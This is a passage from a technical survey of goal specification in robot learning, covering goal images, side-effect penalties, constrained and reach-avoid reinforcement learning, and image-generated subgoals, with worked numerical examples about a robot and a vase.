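−27.7(1 − p) − 50p,

which falls below −35.1 only when p is more than about 0.33. The robot would accept anything up to a one-in-three chance of smashing the vase to save 20 steps. In this reward, breaking the vase costs as much as failing the task, whether the vase is an heirloom or came free with some flowers.

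After one irreparable change, the sparse reward gives the robot no reason to avoid further damage, because the total is −50 whatever else it breaks. The same is true from the start if the photograph shows morning light and it is now evening, because no route can produce a match. A graded distance between the images still penalizes breaking the vase, but only in proportion to the vase's share of the picture.

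### What a narrower goal gives up

The methods for removing irrelevant detail can remove this protection too. A mask over the mug, for example, leaves the vase out of the comparison. Whether other methods keep the protection depends on how they decide what is relevant:

| How the user gives the goal | Missing newspaper | Visibly broken vase |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | counts as an error | counts as an error |
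| Photograph with a mask over the mug | ignored | ignored |
| Sketch of the mug and shelf without the vase | probably ignored | probably ignored |
| Questions about what changed in a demonstration | ignored | ignored |
| Several photographs in which only the newspaper varies | ignored | counts as an error |

A careful demonstrator leaves the vase as it was, so the questions don't cover it. Several photographs work better because the vase looks the same in all of them and so gets a lot of weight. But its exact position also gets a lot of weight, so if someone has since moved the vase to another shelf, the robot may try to put it back.

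### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in AI safety have studied the same problem for rewards in general. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. It will probably knock over a vase of water if the vase is in its way. A designer who foresaw this could subtract points for hitting the vase. In the example above, subtracting 12 points for a collision at step 20 would be enough to make the careful route better. But a room contains many other things the robot could damage, such as walls and electrical sockets, and no designer is likely to list them all. A reward that covers only one aspect of the room gives the robot no reason to avoid damaging the rest, so it could do serious damage for even a tiny gain in speed.

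One general remedy for unwanted side effects is to penalise the robot for any difference between the present state and the initial one. Amodei and colleagues reject the simplest version because the robot would also resist changes that people make. A full goal image has much the same effect, except that the robot compares the present state with the photographed scene. If someone has put flowers in the vase since the photograph was taken, a robot that matches the picture exactly will take them out.

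Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a better comparison. Their robot receives

r − β d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the present state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them and β sets the weight of the penalty. They tested several baselines in small grid worlds:

- With the starting state as the baseline, the robot took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.
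- With the state that would exist if the robot had never acted, it rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be smashed, since the vase would have broken without it.
- With the state that would exist if the robot had skipped only its latest action, it did neither.

The measure d matters too. A simple choice is whether the robot can still get back to the baseline, but this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The sparse goal-image reward has the same flaw. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability:

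d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from state s to state x, and the sum covers all |S| states x. The penalty is the average loss of reachability. Suppose a mug can be on the counter or the shelf, and each of two vases can be whole or broken, which makes eight states. If the robot does nothing, it can reach all eight. It can also reach all eight after moving the mug, so the penalty is 0. Breaking one vase makes four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both makes six unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75.

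A test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) showed the difference. In it, the shortest path pushes a box into a corner from which the robot can't retrieve it. The simple measure failed with every baseline, because even the safe way of pushing the box counted as irreversible. Relative reachability gave a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner. The worlds were small enough for a program to check every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem of side effects.

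When goals are given as pictures, a goal-conditioned value function estimates nearly the same thing as R(s; x). In principle, the network that steers the robot could therefore also estimate how many options an action destroys. But if the network works from camera images and a vase cracks at the back, out of view, its estimate won't reflect the loss of an intact vase. Relative reachability also penalises lost options rather than rough handling, so it doesn't penalise dragging the vase to the edge of the shelf, because the robot can drag it back.

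### Evidence in the room itself

The state of the room before the robot starts also provides information about what people want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase is intact in a room where someone has been walking around, that person probably took care not to break it.

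The strength of this evidence depends on how easily the vase could have been broken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on 40% of her walks through the room, and someone who cared never would. The probability that the vase is still intact after ten walks is 1 if she cares and 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, if she doesn't. A robot that starts from even odds and sees the vase intact should then be 99.4% sure that she cares. If the vase stands in a corner that nobody walks through, both probabilities are 1, and the odds remain even.

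Shah and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. It infers the preferences that best explain the present state, given the possible pasts that could have led to it, and adds them to the stated reward. In their grid worlds, the robot went around a vase that nobody had told it to avoid. It also put a fresh battery in a toy train, while the methods that penalise side effects treated using up a battery as damage. When the vase was on the robot's path but far from the person's usual one, the algorithm found no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked over the vase.

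Something similar could happen on the kitchen shelf. People reach for the mugs at the front, so an intact vase at the back is only weak evidence that anyone has been careful with it. A robot arm, however, may swing through the space at the back. The 2019 algorithm also needed a full model of how the world works and a hand-written list of features, such as the number of broken vases. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), trains networks to simulate backwards from the present state, but still concludes that evidence from that state can't fully replace other information about what people want.

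### Could any reward express the missing rule?

The rewards discussed so far depend on how the end state looks. A broader class, called Markov rewards, can depend on the full current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. Markov rewards can express many rules that a goal image can't. For example, a program can subtract points whenever the gripper presses too hard or touches the vase, if the sensors can detect this.

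In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that even Markov rewards cannot express every task. This holds whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. A ranking of trajectories can include how the robot reaches a goal as well as whether it does. One task that no Markov reward can express is for a robot on a grid to choose any direction and then always move in that direction.

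An example with two choices shows why. Suppose a robot carries two plates past the vase, one at a time, and can go left or right on each trip. The user accepts left both times or right both times, but not a mixture, and the state at the start of the second trip doesn't show which way the robot went on the first. If left-left and right-right both earn the highest possible total reward, then left and right are both best choices on each trip. Going left and then right must therefore earn the same total, although the user rejects it.

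The limit depends on what the state contains. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that these results concern rewards defined on the environment's own states. If the program adds one bit to the state to record which way the robot went on the first trip, a reward can depend on that bit and the problem disappears. Recording every step would be impractical, since a robot with four actions has about 10²⁴ possible 40-step sequences. Abel and colleagues leave rewards based on full histories for later work.

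| Requirement | Match with a photograph | Reward on the full current state | Reward on a state with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug ends up on the shelf | yes | yes | yes |
| Never press harder than 20 newtons | no | yes | yes |
| Never touch the vase | no | yes | yes |
| Pass the vase on the same side both times | no | no | yes |
| Knock before opening the bathroom door | no | no | yes |

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, built such a record for damage in simulated kitchens. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever it suffers harm:

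health(t) = health(t − 1) − total damage at time t.

For mechanical damage, the program calculates a load from the contact forces, counting sudden knocks and steady pressure separately. It then subtracts Λ × max(load − threshold, 0) from the object's health, where Λ sets how quickly damage builds up. A fragile object gets a low threshold and a high Λ. If the vase has a threshold of 20 and a Λ of 2 (again, invented values), a knock with a load of 30 that lasts one time step lowers its health from 100 to 80. According to Fan and colleagues, the benchmark counts a task as safely completed only if every object's health stays above 95, so this attempt fails even if the vase looks untouched.

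With this record, a test of the end state can detect past harm, but only the kinds its designers chose to measure. If the robot slides the vase gently to the edge of the shelf and back, the vase's health stays at 100, so a rule against moving the vase would need a separate record of its movements.

A photograph can show past events only if they left a visible mark. For example, if a paper seal across a cupboard door is intact in the final view, the robot hasn't opened the door. But a robot can break most rules about handling a vase without leaving a mark, so a photograph can't show whether it followed them.

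## How can limits on the way of working be added to a goal?

A user can't show in a photograph of the mug beside an intact vase that the robot mustn't touch the vase in passing. One solution is to give the robot a second number that measures harm and a limit on that number. The user can also show the route in a series of pictures, or describe how the robot should work in words and labels. Pictures and labels make careful behaviour more likely, but they set no limit on the harm a robot may do.

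### A limit on cost

In constrained goal-conditioned learning, each action has a cost c as well as a reward r. The cost is typically 1 if the robot breaks a rule at that step and 0 if it doesn't. Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, state the problem as

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ l.

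E stands for the average over many attempts, and l is the highest average cost the user will accept. The cost doesn't depend on the goal g, so a rule against touching the vase applies whichever photograph the robot receives.

Most learning algorithms can maximise only one number. The usual solution is to put a price on each violation, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π of E[Σ γᵗ (r − λc)] + λl.

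The policy learns to maximise reward minus λ times cost. Meanwhile, the program raises λ if the average cost is above l and lowers it if it is below. In the earlier example, a collision penalty of 12 points was enough to make the careful route past the vase better than the careless one. With a multiplier, the designer doesn't need to work out this penalty, because the program keeps raising λ until the robot changes its route. The designer only has to choose the limit, which is easier to relate to what the user wants.

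Because the limit applies to an average, it doesn't protect any particular vase. Ignoring the discount, a limit of 0.1 touches per attempt allows one touch in every tenth attempt, but also a hundred touches in one attempt out of a thousand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) instead limits the probability that an attempt breaks the rule at all. This rules out averaging many touches in one attempt against none in others, but with a limit of 1%, a robot that puts a mug away three times a day could still hit the vase about 11 times a year.

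A further problem arises if the cost can be negative, as when it measures how far the robot is from a force limit. Suppose the limit is 20 newtons and the force at four successive steps is 10, 10, 35 and 10. The differences from the limit are −10, −10, 15 and −10, which add up to −15, so the total looks safe even though the robot pressed much too hard once. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, avoid this by having the critic estimate the worst future value instead of the sum. If h(s) is above zero only in states that count as failures, training moves the estimate R(s, a) towards

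(1 − γ)h(s′) + γ max(h(s′), R(s′, a′)).

In the example, the maximum is 15, so the calm steps can't hide the violation.

Even a well-chosen limit may not hold in practice. Cao and colleagues point out that errors in the estimated cost can keep the true cost above the limit. They also found that a single policy learns inefficiently when it has to both pursue the goal and respect the limit.

### A second policy for dangerous moments

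Some systems therefore use one policy to reach the goal and another to keep the robot within the limits. In *Recovery RL* (2020), the robot first learns a recovery policy and an estimate of risk from recorded data. The task policy then proposes each action, but if the estimated risk is too high, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. The program stores the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had led to it. This lets the task policy keep learning while the recovery policy chooses the actions, although the record of what the task policy's actions do is no longer strictly accurate.

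Cao and colleagues adapted this approach to goals and to learning entirely from recorded data. Their method, Recovery-based Supervised Learning (RbSL), uses the goal-conditioned policy while the estimated future cost Q_C(s, a, g) is at most l, and the recovery policy when it is higher. They also changed hindsight relabelling so that an attempt that ends in the unsafe area keeps its original goal. This prevents the robot from learning that reaching the area is a success. The rule as stated checks only the final state, so an attempt that passes through the unsafe area and out again could still become an example of success.

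The recovery policy learns only from attempts that reached the goal but included unsafe steps on the way. Attempts that were safe throughout don't show how to escape danger, and random ones are of little use for training. The program also removes the penalty for the last unsafe step before the robot reaches safety, so that leaving the unsafe area doesn't count against it.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a target with an obstacle in the scene. Half of the training data came from an expert policy and half from random movements. RbSL succeeded in 93.6% of attempts with an average cost of 1.41. The four other methods succeeded in 44.7% to 91% of attempts, with average costs from 1.90 to 7.65. When the arm had to slide an object to a target, RbSL was safer but less successful than the most successful alternative. It succeeded in 45.9% of attempts with an average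 cost of 0.77, compared with 51.6% and 3.02 for the alternative.

These obstacles were solid, so hitting one also tended to stop the robot from reaching its goal. A rule against touching a light vase is harder to learn, because the robot can push the vase aside and still reach the goal.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use a second policy to prevent accidents during training as well. They first train a safety policy in simulation without any goals, since avoiding a fall requires much the same skills wherever the robot is going. They then train the goal-conditioned policy, with the safety policy able to take over. The program can decide when to switch based on only the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, because a good average can hide a serious risk.

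They tested this on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated drone. In both cases, doing nothing leads to failure, so an emergency stop wouldn't help. They report that the method explored many goals with very few mistakes. They don't offer a theoretical guarantee, which would require strong assumptions about the environment and a nearly perfect safety policy.

### Telling the robot which regions to avoid

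The user may want to name a new hazard without retraining the robot, for example when someone moves the vase. Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, describe a policy called RADT that takes a goal and a list of regions to avoid as inputs. Each region has a position and a size, and the list can be any length.

RADT needs no reward or cost function for training. It learns from random movements by relabelling both what the robot reached and what it avoided:

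1. The program takes a recorded attempt and makes its final state the goal.
2. It picks regions that the attempt happened to avoid, adds them to the instruction and labels the attempt a success, z = 1.
3. It makes a copy with the same states and actions, but picks regions that the attempt passed through and labels this copy a failure, z = 0.
4. The network learns to predict the recorded actions from the goal, the regions, the label and the attempt so far.
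5. At run time, the user supplies the goal and the regions, and the program always sets z to 1.

If the arm once swung over the left half of a table, for example, the recording shows how to avoid a vase on the right and how to hit one on the left, even though there was no vase on the table. The two copies of the recording contain identical movements, so the network has to learn how the movements relate to the regions to distinguish success from failure.

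Li and Zitnik tested RADT on a simulated arm that had to reach a point while avoiding a box, which the arm could pass through. They compared RADT with RbSL and with AM-Lag, a method that uses a Lagrange multiplier. They trained RADT only on boxes up to 0.16 wide and tested it on larger ones without retraining, but they retrained the other methods for each width. The first figure in each cell is the average share of steps the arm spent inside the box, and the second is how often it reached the goal.

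| Width of the box | RADT | AM-Lag | RbSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 4.9%, 98.9% | 1.1%, 95.0% | 36.2%, 99.4% |
| 0.20 | 16.4%, 98.3% | 25.5%, 95.5% | 57.1%, 100% |
| 0.24 | 40.9%, 100% | 45.7%, 96.4% | 70.1%, 100% |

RADT coped well with boxes it hadn't trained on, but it didn't guarantee that the arm would avoid them. With the widest box, the arm reached its goal every time but spent two fifths of its steps in the area it was supposed to avoid. RbSL did far worse than its earlier results would suggest. Solid obstacles had probably made its earlier task easier, and here it had only random movements to learn from, while its recovery policy depends on successful examples.

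Li and Zitnik deliberately don't give avoiding the regions priority over reaching the goal, because in some tasks avoidance is impossible. They also applied RADT to a simulation of cell reprogramming, in which the policy chooses genetic changes that turn one type of cell into another. From one starting point, every route to the target passed through the state that the policy was supposed to avoid. RADT passed through it anyway but spent fewer steps there. This may be sensible for a delivery robot that meets roadworks, but a user would probably prefer a robot to stop rather than risk breaking an heirloom vase.

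A preliminary experiment in the same paper comes closer to using goal images. In a simple maze, the policy received the current state, the goal and the regions to avoid as pictures, which an image encoder turned into codes. It avoided the regions better than the alternatives and reached the goal at least as often. In principle, a user could therefore give a robot one picture of the goal and others of what to avoid. This would work for keeping the robot out of certain places, but not for limiting its force.

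### Learning from a fall

Sometimes the only evidence of harm is that the attempt ended early. Safe-CRL, Li and colleagues' version of contrastive reinforcement learning, needs only this one-bit signal. It corrects the overrating of short attempts described earlier by estimating a survival mass, Z(s, a). This is the chance that the robot will still be going at a randomly chosen future moment, with more weight on the near future. For a recorded attempt that continues for L more steps before a failure, the corresponding figure is

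1 − γᴸ.

With γ = 0.99, it is about 0.10 if the robot falls after ten steps and 0.95 if it falls after 300. The program uses this figure in two ways. It gives short attempts less weight when it trains the critic, and it has the policy choose actions with a high value of

f(s, a, g) + log Z(s, a).

If two actions have the same score f but survival masses Z of 0.95 and 0.10, the safer action's total is about 2.25 higher, so the riskier action would need an f that much higher to match it. A small extra network learns Z by predicting, for each recorded step, whether the robot was still going at a randomly chosen later time.

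Li and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with the uncorrected method on 12 simulated tasks, using networks with 64 layers for all but the two simplest. The robots were a moving point, a car, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The researchers made falls more likely by lowering the floor's friction and weakening the humanoid's joints. Each attempt lasted up to 1,000 steps. The table shows six of the tasks, with the uncorrected method's result first in each cell and Safe-CRL's second.

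| Task | Steps before failure or time limit | Steps spent at the goal | Attempts that reached the goal at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point among moving obstacles | 555, 632 | 1.9, 2.0 | 82%, 83% |
| Four-legged robot, open floor | 422, 911 | 277, 684 | 87%, 81% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 300, 768 | 122, 371 | 62%, 52% |
| Humanoid, open floor | 146, 386 | 22, 266 | 61%, 79% |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 130, 374 | 0.6, 200 | 6%, 32% |
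| Humanoid, large field with pitfalls | 112, 647 | 8, 474 | 31%, 67% |

Average survival and time at the goal rose in all 12 tasks. The share of attempts that ever reached the goal fell in five tasks, all with the four-legged robot. Before the correction, that robot often dashed to the goal and then fell over. With the correction, it reached fewer goals but stayed at them much longer. This is an improvement if the robot has to remain standing, but a user who only needs it to touch the goal once might prefer the old policy.

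The choice of action mattered more than the weighting in the critic. On the open-floor humanoid task, with 16-layer networks, changing only the critic raised the time at the goal from 14 to 28 steps. Adding only log Z to the policy's score raised it to 289, and making both changes raised it to 297. The extra network added 2.8% to the average training time.

Safe-CRL makes survival more likely but doesn't guarantee it. On the open floor, the humanoid lasted an average of 386 steps out of a possible 1,000, so at least 61% of attempts must have ended in a fall.

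Li and colleagues also had to define failure for each task. Falling counted as failure for the walking robots, and so did entering a pitfall, but touching a maze wall didn't, so a robot could hit walls with no direct penalty. The method also doesn't cover harm that lets the attempt continue, such as scratching the shelf.

### Detecting the harm

All these constraints require someone to define the harm and some way to detect it. A kitchen would need force sensors, extra cameras or a person to inspect the vase, because undetected damage adds nothing to the cost.

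A learned detector also needs examples of what to detect. Quessy and colleagues trained a system to predict from small camera images whether an action will break a rule, and its training data had to include deliberate violations. Colliding with a block in a simulation is harmless, but collecting similar examples with real vases would mean breaking many of them.

Too little data can also make a robot so cautious that it doesn't move. In one navigation task, the system never learned to reach the goal from fewer than 125 demonstrations. Its failed attempts shrank the set of states it classified as safe, until it predicted that every move would be unsafe and stayed at the start. When Quessy and colleagues had the program discard recent attempts after a run of poor results, 25 demonstrations were enough for the same task.

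### Showing the route

A user can show the robot how to do the job instead of defining a cost function. For example, a series of subgoal images could show the mug in the gripper, then above the vase, then on the shelf. The robot must match each image before moving to the next. The user can also provide a video, which amounts to a very dense series of images. *Vid2Robot* (2024) is an early example of a policy that takes a video of a person doing a task as its instruction.

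Pictures can specify some things that a single photograph of the result can't. If one picture shows a cloth on the bare shelf and the next shows the mug there, the robot has to wipe the shelf first. A picture of the gripper to the left of the vase rules out keeping to the right for the whole trip. But what happens between two pictures is still open. If the gripper can move at speed v, and two pictures taken T seconds apart show it at places a distance d apart, it can stray from the straight line between them by up to

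½ √((vT)² − d²).

Suppose the gripper can move at 25 cm per second but covers an average of only 5 cm per second between the pictures:

| Time between pictures | Distance between the two places | Furthest the gripper can stray | Pictures for a 40-second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 20 cm | 49 cm | 10 |
| 1 second | 5 cm | 12 cm | 40 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.5 cm | 1.2 cm | 400 |

If the pictures are four seconds apart, the robot could match every one and still hit a vase half a metre from the intended route. If the sparse reward applies to each stage, the robot again scores best by taking the fastest route to the next picture, even if the vase is in the way. Pictures a tenth of a second apart would almost completely fix the gripper's path if the robot matched them all.

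The pictures don't specify force, however close together they are. A gripper holding a rigid mug with 5 newtons looks the same as one holding it with 50. A hard grip would visibly squash a soft sponge, but a glass vase may show no strain before it breaks.

A longer series of pictures also specifies more irrelevant detail. The old newspaper can appear in all ten photographs, and the photographs fix the route even if someone has since put a chair in the way. The user also usually has to do the job to take them. Software that generates each subgoal image from the robot's current view avoids much of this, but the software then determines the route instead of the user.

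### Describing the manner: π0.7

Instead of showing each movement, the user can ask for work of a certain kind, such as fast work without mistakes. The robotics company Physical Intelligence built this into a policy that it released in April 2026 and that Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe. The policy has about 5 billion parameters and controls several kinds of robot. Besides the camera images and the positions of the joints, it takes a prompt with up to five kinds of information:

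- **The task and subtask in words.** The task might be to peel vegetables, and the current subtask to pick up the peeler.
- **Subgoal images.** These show how the scene should look a few seconds later, with a separate image for each of up to three cameras.
- **Speed.** This is the length of the whole attempt in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500.
- **Quality and mistakes.** People rated each training attempt from 1 to 5 and marked the segments in which the robot made a mistake, such as missing an object or doing the wrong subtask.
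- **Control mode.** This states whether the commands are for the joints or for the gripper's position.

One example in the paper specifies a speed of 8,000 steps (2 minutes 40 seconds at 50 steps a second), a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

The subgoal images supply details that are awkward to put into words. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, but a subgoal image from the viewpoint of the robot's wrist camera can show the grip. A separate model with 14 billion parameters generates these images.

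The labels for speed, quality and mistakes allow the policy to learn from poor examples. Its training data includes failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and recordings of earlier policies. A policy that imitated all of this without the labels would blend good and bad behaviour. With them, the network learns to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, so the user can later ask for the good kind.

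During training, the program randomly leaves out parts of the prompt so that the policy can work without them. It includes subgoal images in only 25% of the examples. With an image of the near future, the network mainly has to infer which movement leads from one image to the other, and it learns this much faster than acting without the image. In examples with subgoal images, the program drops the written subtask 30% of the time. It also drops all the labels for speed, quality and mistakes in 15% of examples, and sometimes drops individual labels in the rest.

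A quarter of the real subgoal images come from the end of the current subtask. The rest come from random moments up to four seconds ahead. The training data also includes many images generated by the model, so that the policy learns to handle their flaws.

At run time, a person or another network supplies the subtask. The program requests new subgoal images whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. Generating them takes about 1.25 seconds on four graphics processors, and the robot uses the old images until they are ready. The program always specifies a quality of 5 and no mistakes. It sets the speed label so that only 15% of the training attempts at that task were faster.

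This last setting may not suit a user who is worried about a vase. Ai and colleagues note that faster attempts often contain fewer mistakes, which makes sense for folding laundry because fumbling takes time. But when a robot works near fragile objects, its fastest attempts may be the ones that passed closest to them.

### Tests with and without the extra information

Ai and colleagues tested the labels on making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. The policy did better with the labels than without them on every task, especially in successes per hour. It also did worse when its training data left out the attempts by earlier policies. The paper gives these results only in charts.

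In another experiment, they sorted recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained policies on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. With labels, the policy kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality of the data fell. Without labels, adding worse data could make the policy worse. This supports the explanation that the labels separate good examples from bad ones.

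The effect of subgoal images depended on the task, and again most results appear only in charts:

| Test | Effect of adding subgoal images |
|---|---|
| Unusual instructions, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" | better |
| Moving food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of the training data | essential for success |
| Folding laundry on a robot that had no laundry examples | much better |
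| New kitchen tasks with step-by-step spoken guidance | better |
| Short new tasks, such as spinning a desk fan | about the same |

On the unfamiliar laundry robot, the policy with subgoal images folded shirts successfully in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who had never folded shirts by remote control on that robot, succeeded in 80.6%. Overall, success rates were often above 90% for familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot.

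These tests mostly measured whether the robot finished the job and how fast, so the success rates are weak evidence of how gently it handled things. A few scoring rules also covered how the robot worked. A box had to be free of major damage, the steps for making espresso had to be in the right order, and a robot that drove through a door earned one of its three points for not bumping into the doorway.

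### What "Mistake: false" does

The policy learns to choose actions that are likely given the prompt. If it learned the training data perfectly, setting the mistake label to false would give each action a the probability

P(a | o, no mistake) = P(a | o) × P(no mistake | o, a) / P(no mistake | o),

where o is what the robot observes. The label therefore favours an action to the extent that it appeared in segments without a mistake. It doesn't make the policy search for the safest action or check what will happen next.

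In an invented example, the robot passed close to the vase in 70% of the training segments and kept well clear in the other 30%. People marked a mistake in 10% of the close passes and 1% of the wide ones. With the label set to false, the policy still passes close 68% of the time, because most close passes went well. The chance of a mistake falls only from 7.3% to 7.1%.

Physical Intelligence can strengthen the labels' effect with classifier-free guidance, which compares the policy's predictions with and without the labels and exaggerates the difference. In this simplified example, the strongest setting that Ai and colleagues used would reduce the share of close passes to about 63% and the chance of a mistake to 6.7%.

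The label works much better when the action itself reveals the mistake. If the gripper closes several centimetres away from a handle, people will have marked nearly every such segment as a mistake, so the label makes this movement very unlikely. The label does little about risks that usually turn out well, such as close passes, because the ones that went wrong drop out of the "no mistake" examples. This is the selection effect behind hindsight bias. RADT's success label has the same weakness when outcomes depend on chance.

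The label "Mistake: false" also means only that the people who marked the recordings didn't see a mistake. If they missed a light knock against the vase, the policy may have learned from it as an example of good work. The user could add a force limit to the robot's controls, which would work regardless of the prompt, but someone would still have to decide how much force the vase can withstand.

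## Can software draw the goal image from a written instruction?

A goal photograph is of little use if someone has to do the task before taking it. A goal-image generator avoids this problem. It is an image-editing or video model that takes the robot's current view and a written instruction, such as "put the mug beside the vase", and draws how the scene should look afterwards.

The generator edits the current view, so its picture has this evening's light and no old newspaper for the robot to put back. But the software, not the user, determines exactly where the mug stands in the picture.

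### SuSIE: a new picture every few seconds

Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*, built an early system of this kind, called SuSIE. They started from InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits photographs according to written commands, because doing a task on a table amounts to editing the camera's view of it. SuSIE has two networks, which learn separately:

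- **The editor** learns from videos with written labels. Training takes a frame sᵢ, the label l and a frame sⱼ from a little later in the same video, and raises log p(sⱼ | sᵢ, l).
- **The goal-conditioned policy** learns by imitating relabelled robot recordings, with goal images from the near future. It never receives the words.

Each network can therefore use data that the other can't. The editor doesn't need motor commands, so it learned from about 75,000 clips of people handling objects as well as 45,000 labelled robot trajectories. The policy doesn't need labels, so it could use another 15,000 unlabelled robot trajectories.

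At run time, the two networks take turns:

1. The editor draws a subgoal image from the current view and the instruction.
2. The policy pursues that image for a fixed number of steps.
3. The editor draws a new subgoal from the new view, and the cycle repeats until time runs out.

Nothing checks whether the robot reached a subgoal. If it drops the mug, the next picture simply starts from the dropped mug.

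Black and colleagues tested SuSIE on nine tasks in three scenes with a real robot arm. They compared it with a policy of the same design that takes the written instruction directly, and with RT-2-X, a Google model with 55 billion parameters that also follows written instructions. They also compared it with a policy given a real photograph of the finished task.

| Scene | Instruction only | RT-2-X | Photograph of the result | SuSIE |
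|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar table and objects | 63% | 43% | 83% | 87% |
| Familiar table, new background and distractors | 20% | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| New table surface, some new objects | 18% | 75% | 78% | 88% |

Drawn pictures did better than real ones, even though a photograph can't contain a drawing error, because SuSIE's pictures show the next stage of the work instead of the final result. Both tasks in the second scene involved a plastic bell pepper that was light, smooth and almost as wide as the gripper. A photograph of the pepper in a pot doesn't show how to hold it, whereas a subgoal image can show the gripper closed around it. When the task was to put an eggplant in a pot, the photograph worked better (100% against 70%). The table is therefore evidence for using nearby goals, and real photographs of each stage might have worked at least as well as drawn pictures.

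The gripper's position in the goal image probably matters a great deal. The goal-conditioned policy in the DynaGuide experiments may have learned to move to wherever the gripper appeared in that image. The same behavior helps in SuSIE, because its editor draws the gripper where it should be next.

The editor also benefits from its training before any robot data. When the researchers trained the same network from random weights, it misinterpreted tasks, produced badly flawed images or left the view unchanged. A version that kept the web training but left out the videos of people succeeded in 30% of attempts in the second scene, compared with 50% for the full version, and added more nonexistent objects to the background. The policy mostly worked despite these objects, which suggests that it relies mainly on the gripper and the target object.

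### Rejecting pictures that lead the wrong way

SuSIE's editor sometimes draws a scene that is plausible but unrelated to the instruction. One such picture can spoil an attempt, because the editor draws the next picture from wherever the robot has ended up. *GHIL-Glue* adds a filter. The generator draws four to eight candidates, and a classifier f(s, g, l) estimates the probability that moving from the current view s to the picture g makes progress on the instruction l. The policy receives only the candidate with the highest score.

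The classifier needs examples of image pairs that don't show progress on the instructed task, and a program makes these from good recordings. It swaps in the wrong instruction in 40% of them, reverses the order of the two images in another 40%, and takes the goal image from a different moment or recording in the remaining 20%. Without the reversed pairs, the classifier might not learn to distinguish a mug being put on the shelf from one being taken off it.

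In one example, the instruction was to put a piece of sushi in a bowl. Seven of the eight candidate images showed the robot putting it in a drawer, and the classifier picked the eighth. But a classifier can only choose among the images it gets. If each image independently has a one in eight chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 66% with eight candidates and 41% with four.

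On the CALVIN simulator, where the robot receives five instructions in a row, SuSIE completed an average of 2.94 before failing. The filter alone raised this to 2.96. Training with separate colour changes and crops for the view and the goal image raised it to 3.51, and using both raised it to 3.69. Choosing better goal images evidently helps little unless the policy can tolerate their flaws. On a real arm, the full method succeeded in 84 of 120 attempts at four tasks, compared with 65 for SuSIE and 74 for OpenVLA, a policy that follows written instructions.

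The filter can also choose badly. Given the instruction to put a banana in a drawer, the classifier chose a picture of the banana going into a bowl, possibly because the training data contained so many bowls. The robot moved towards the bowl, but the next set of pictures all showed the drawer, so the robot corrected course in time. If the policy had received only the first picture, nothing in its input would have shown that the bowl was wrong.

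### Adding one picture to an existing policy

*GIFT*, published in September 2026, adds a drawn goal image to policies that already follow written instructions. An editor draws one picture of the finished task at the start, and the robot uses it for the whole attempt. At each step, an image encoder turns the goal image and the current view into lists of features, F_g and F_t, and the program combines them as

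E_t = Z(P_g(F_g − F_t)) + P_o(F_t).

P_g and P_o convert the features into a form the policy can use, and Z is a layer whose weights all start at zero. Before training, the first term is zero, so the goal image has no effect on the policy's input. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights gradually, so a sudden unfamiliar signal doesn't disrupt what the policy has already learned. Most of the original network stays frozen, and a single pass through the data is enough.

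In SIMPLER, a simulator designed to predict results on real robots, the picture raised the success rate of a policy called CogACT from 74.5% to 80.5% in scenes that resemble the real laboratory. In scenes with varied backgrounds, lighting and distractors, the rate rose from 61.3% to 74.7%. But CogACT became slightly worse at picking up a can, and OpenVLA never managed to put an apple in a drawer, with or without the picture.

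*GR-MG* (2024) reports a similar limit for a policy that takes both the instruction and a picture generated from it. After 10 or 30 examples of a new task, its generator could draw accurate goal images, but the policy still struggled to reach those goals. Black and colleagues also found that the policy often limited SuSIE's performance. They trained SuSIE's editor without information about what the policy can do, so it may draw a grasp that the robot can't perform.

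### Which pictures make good goals?

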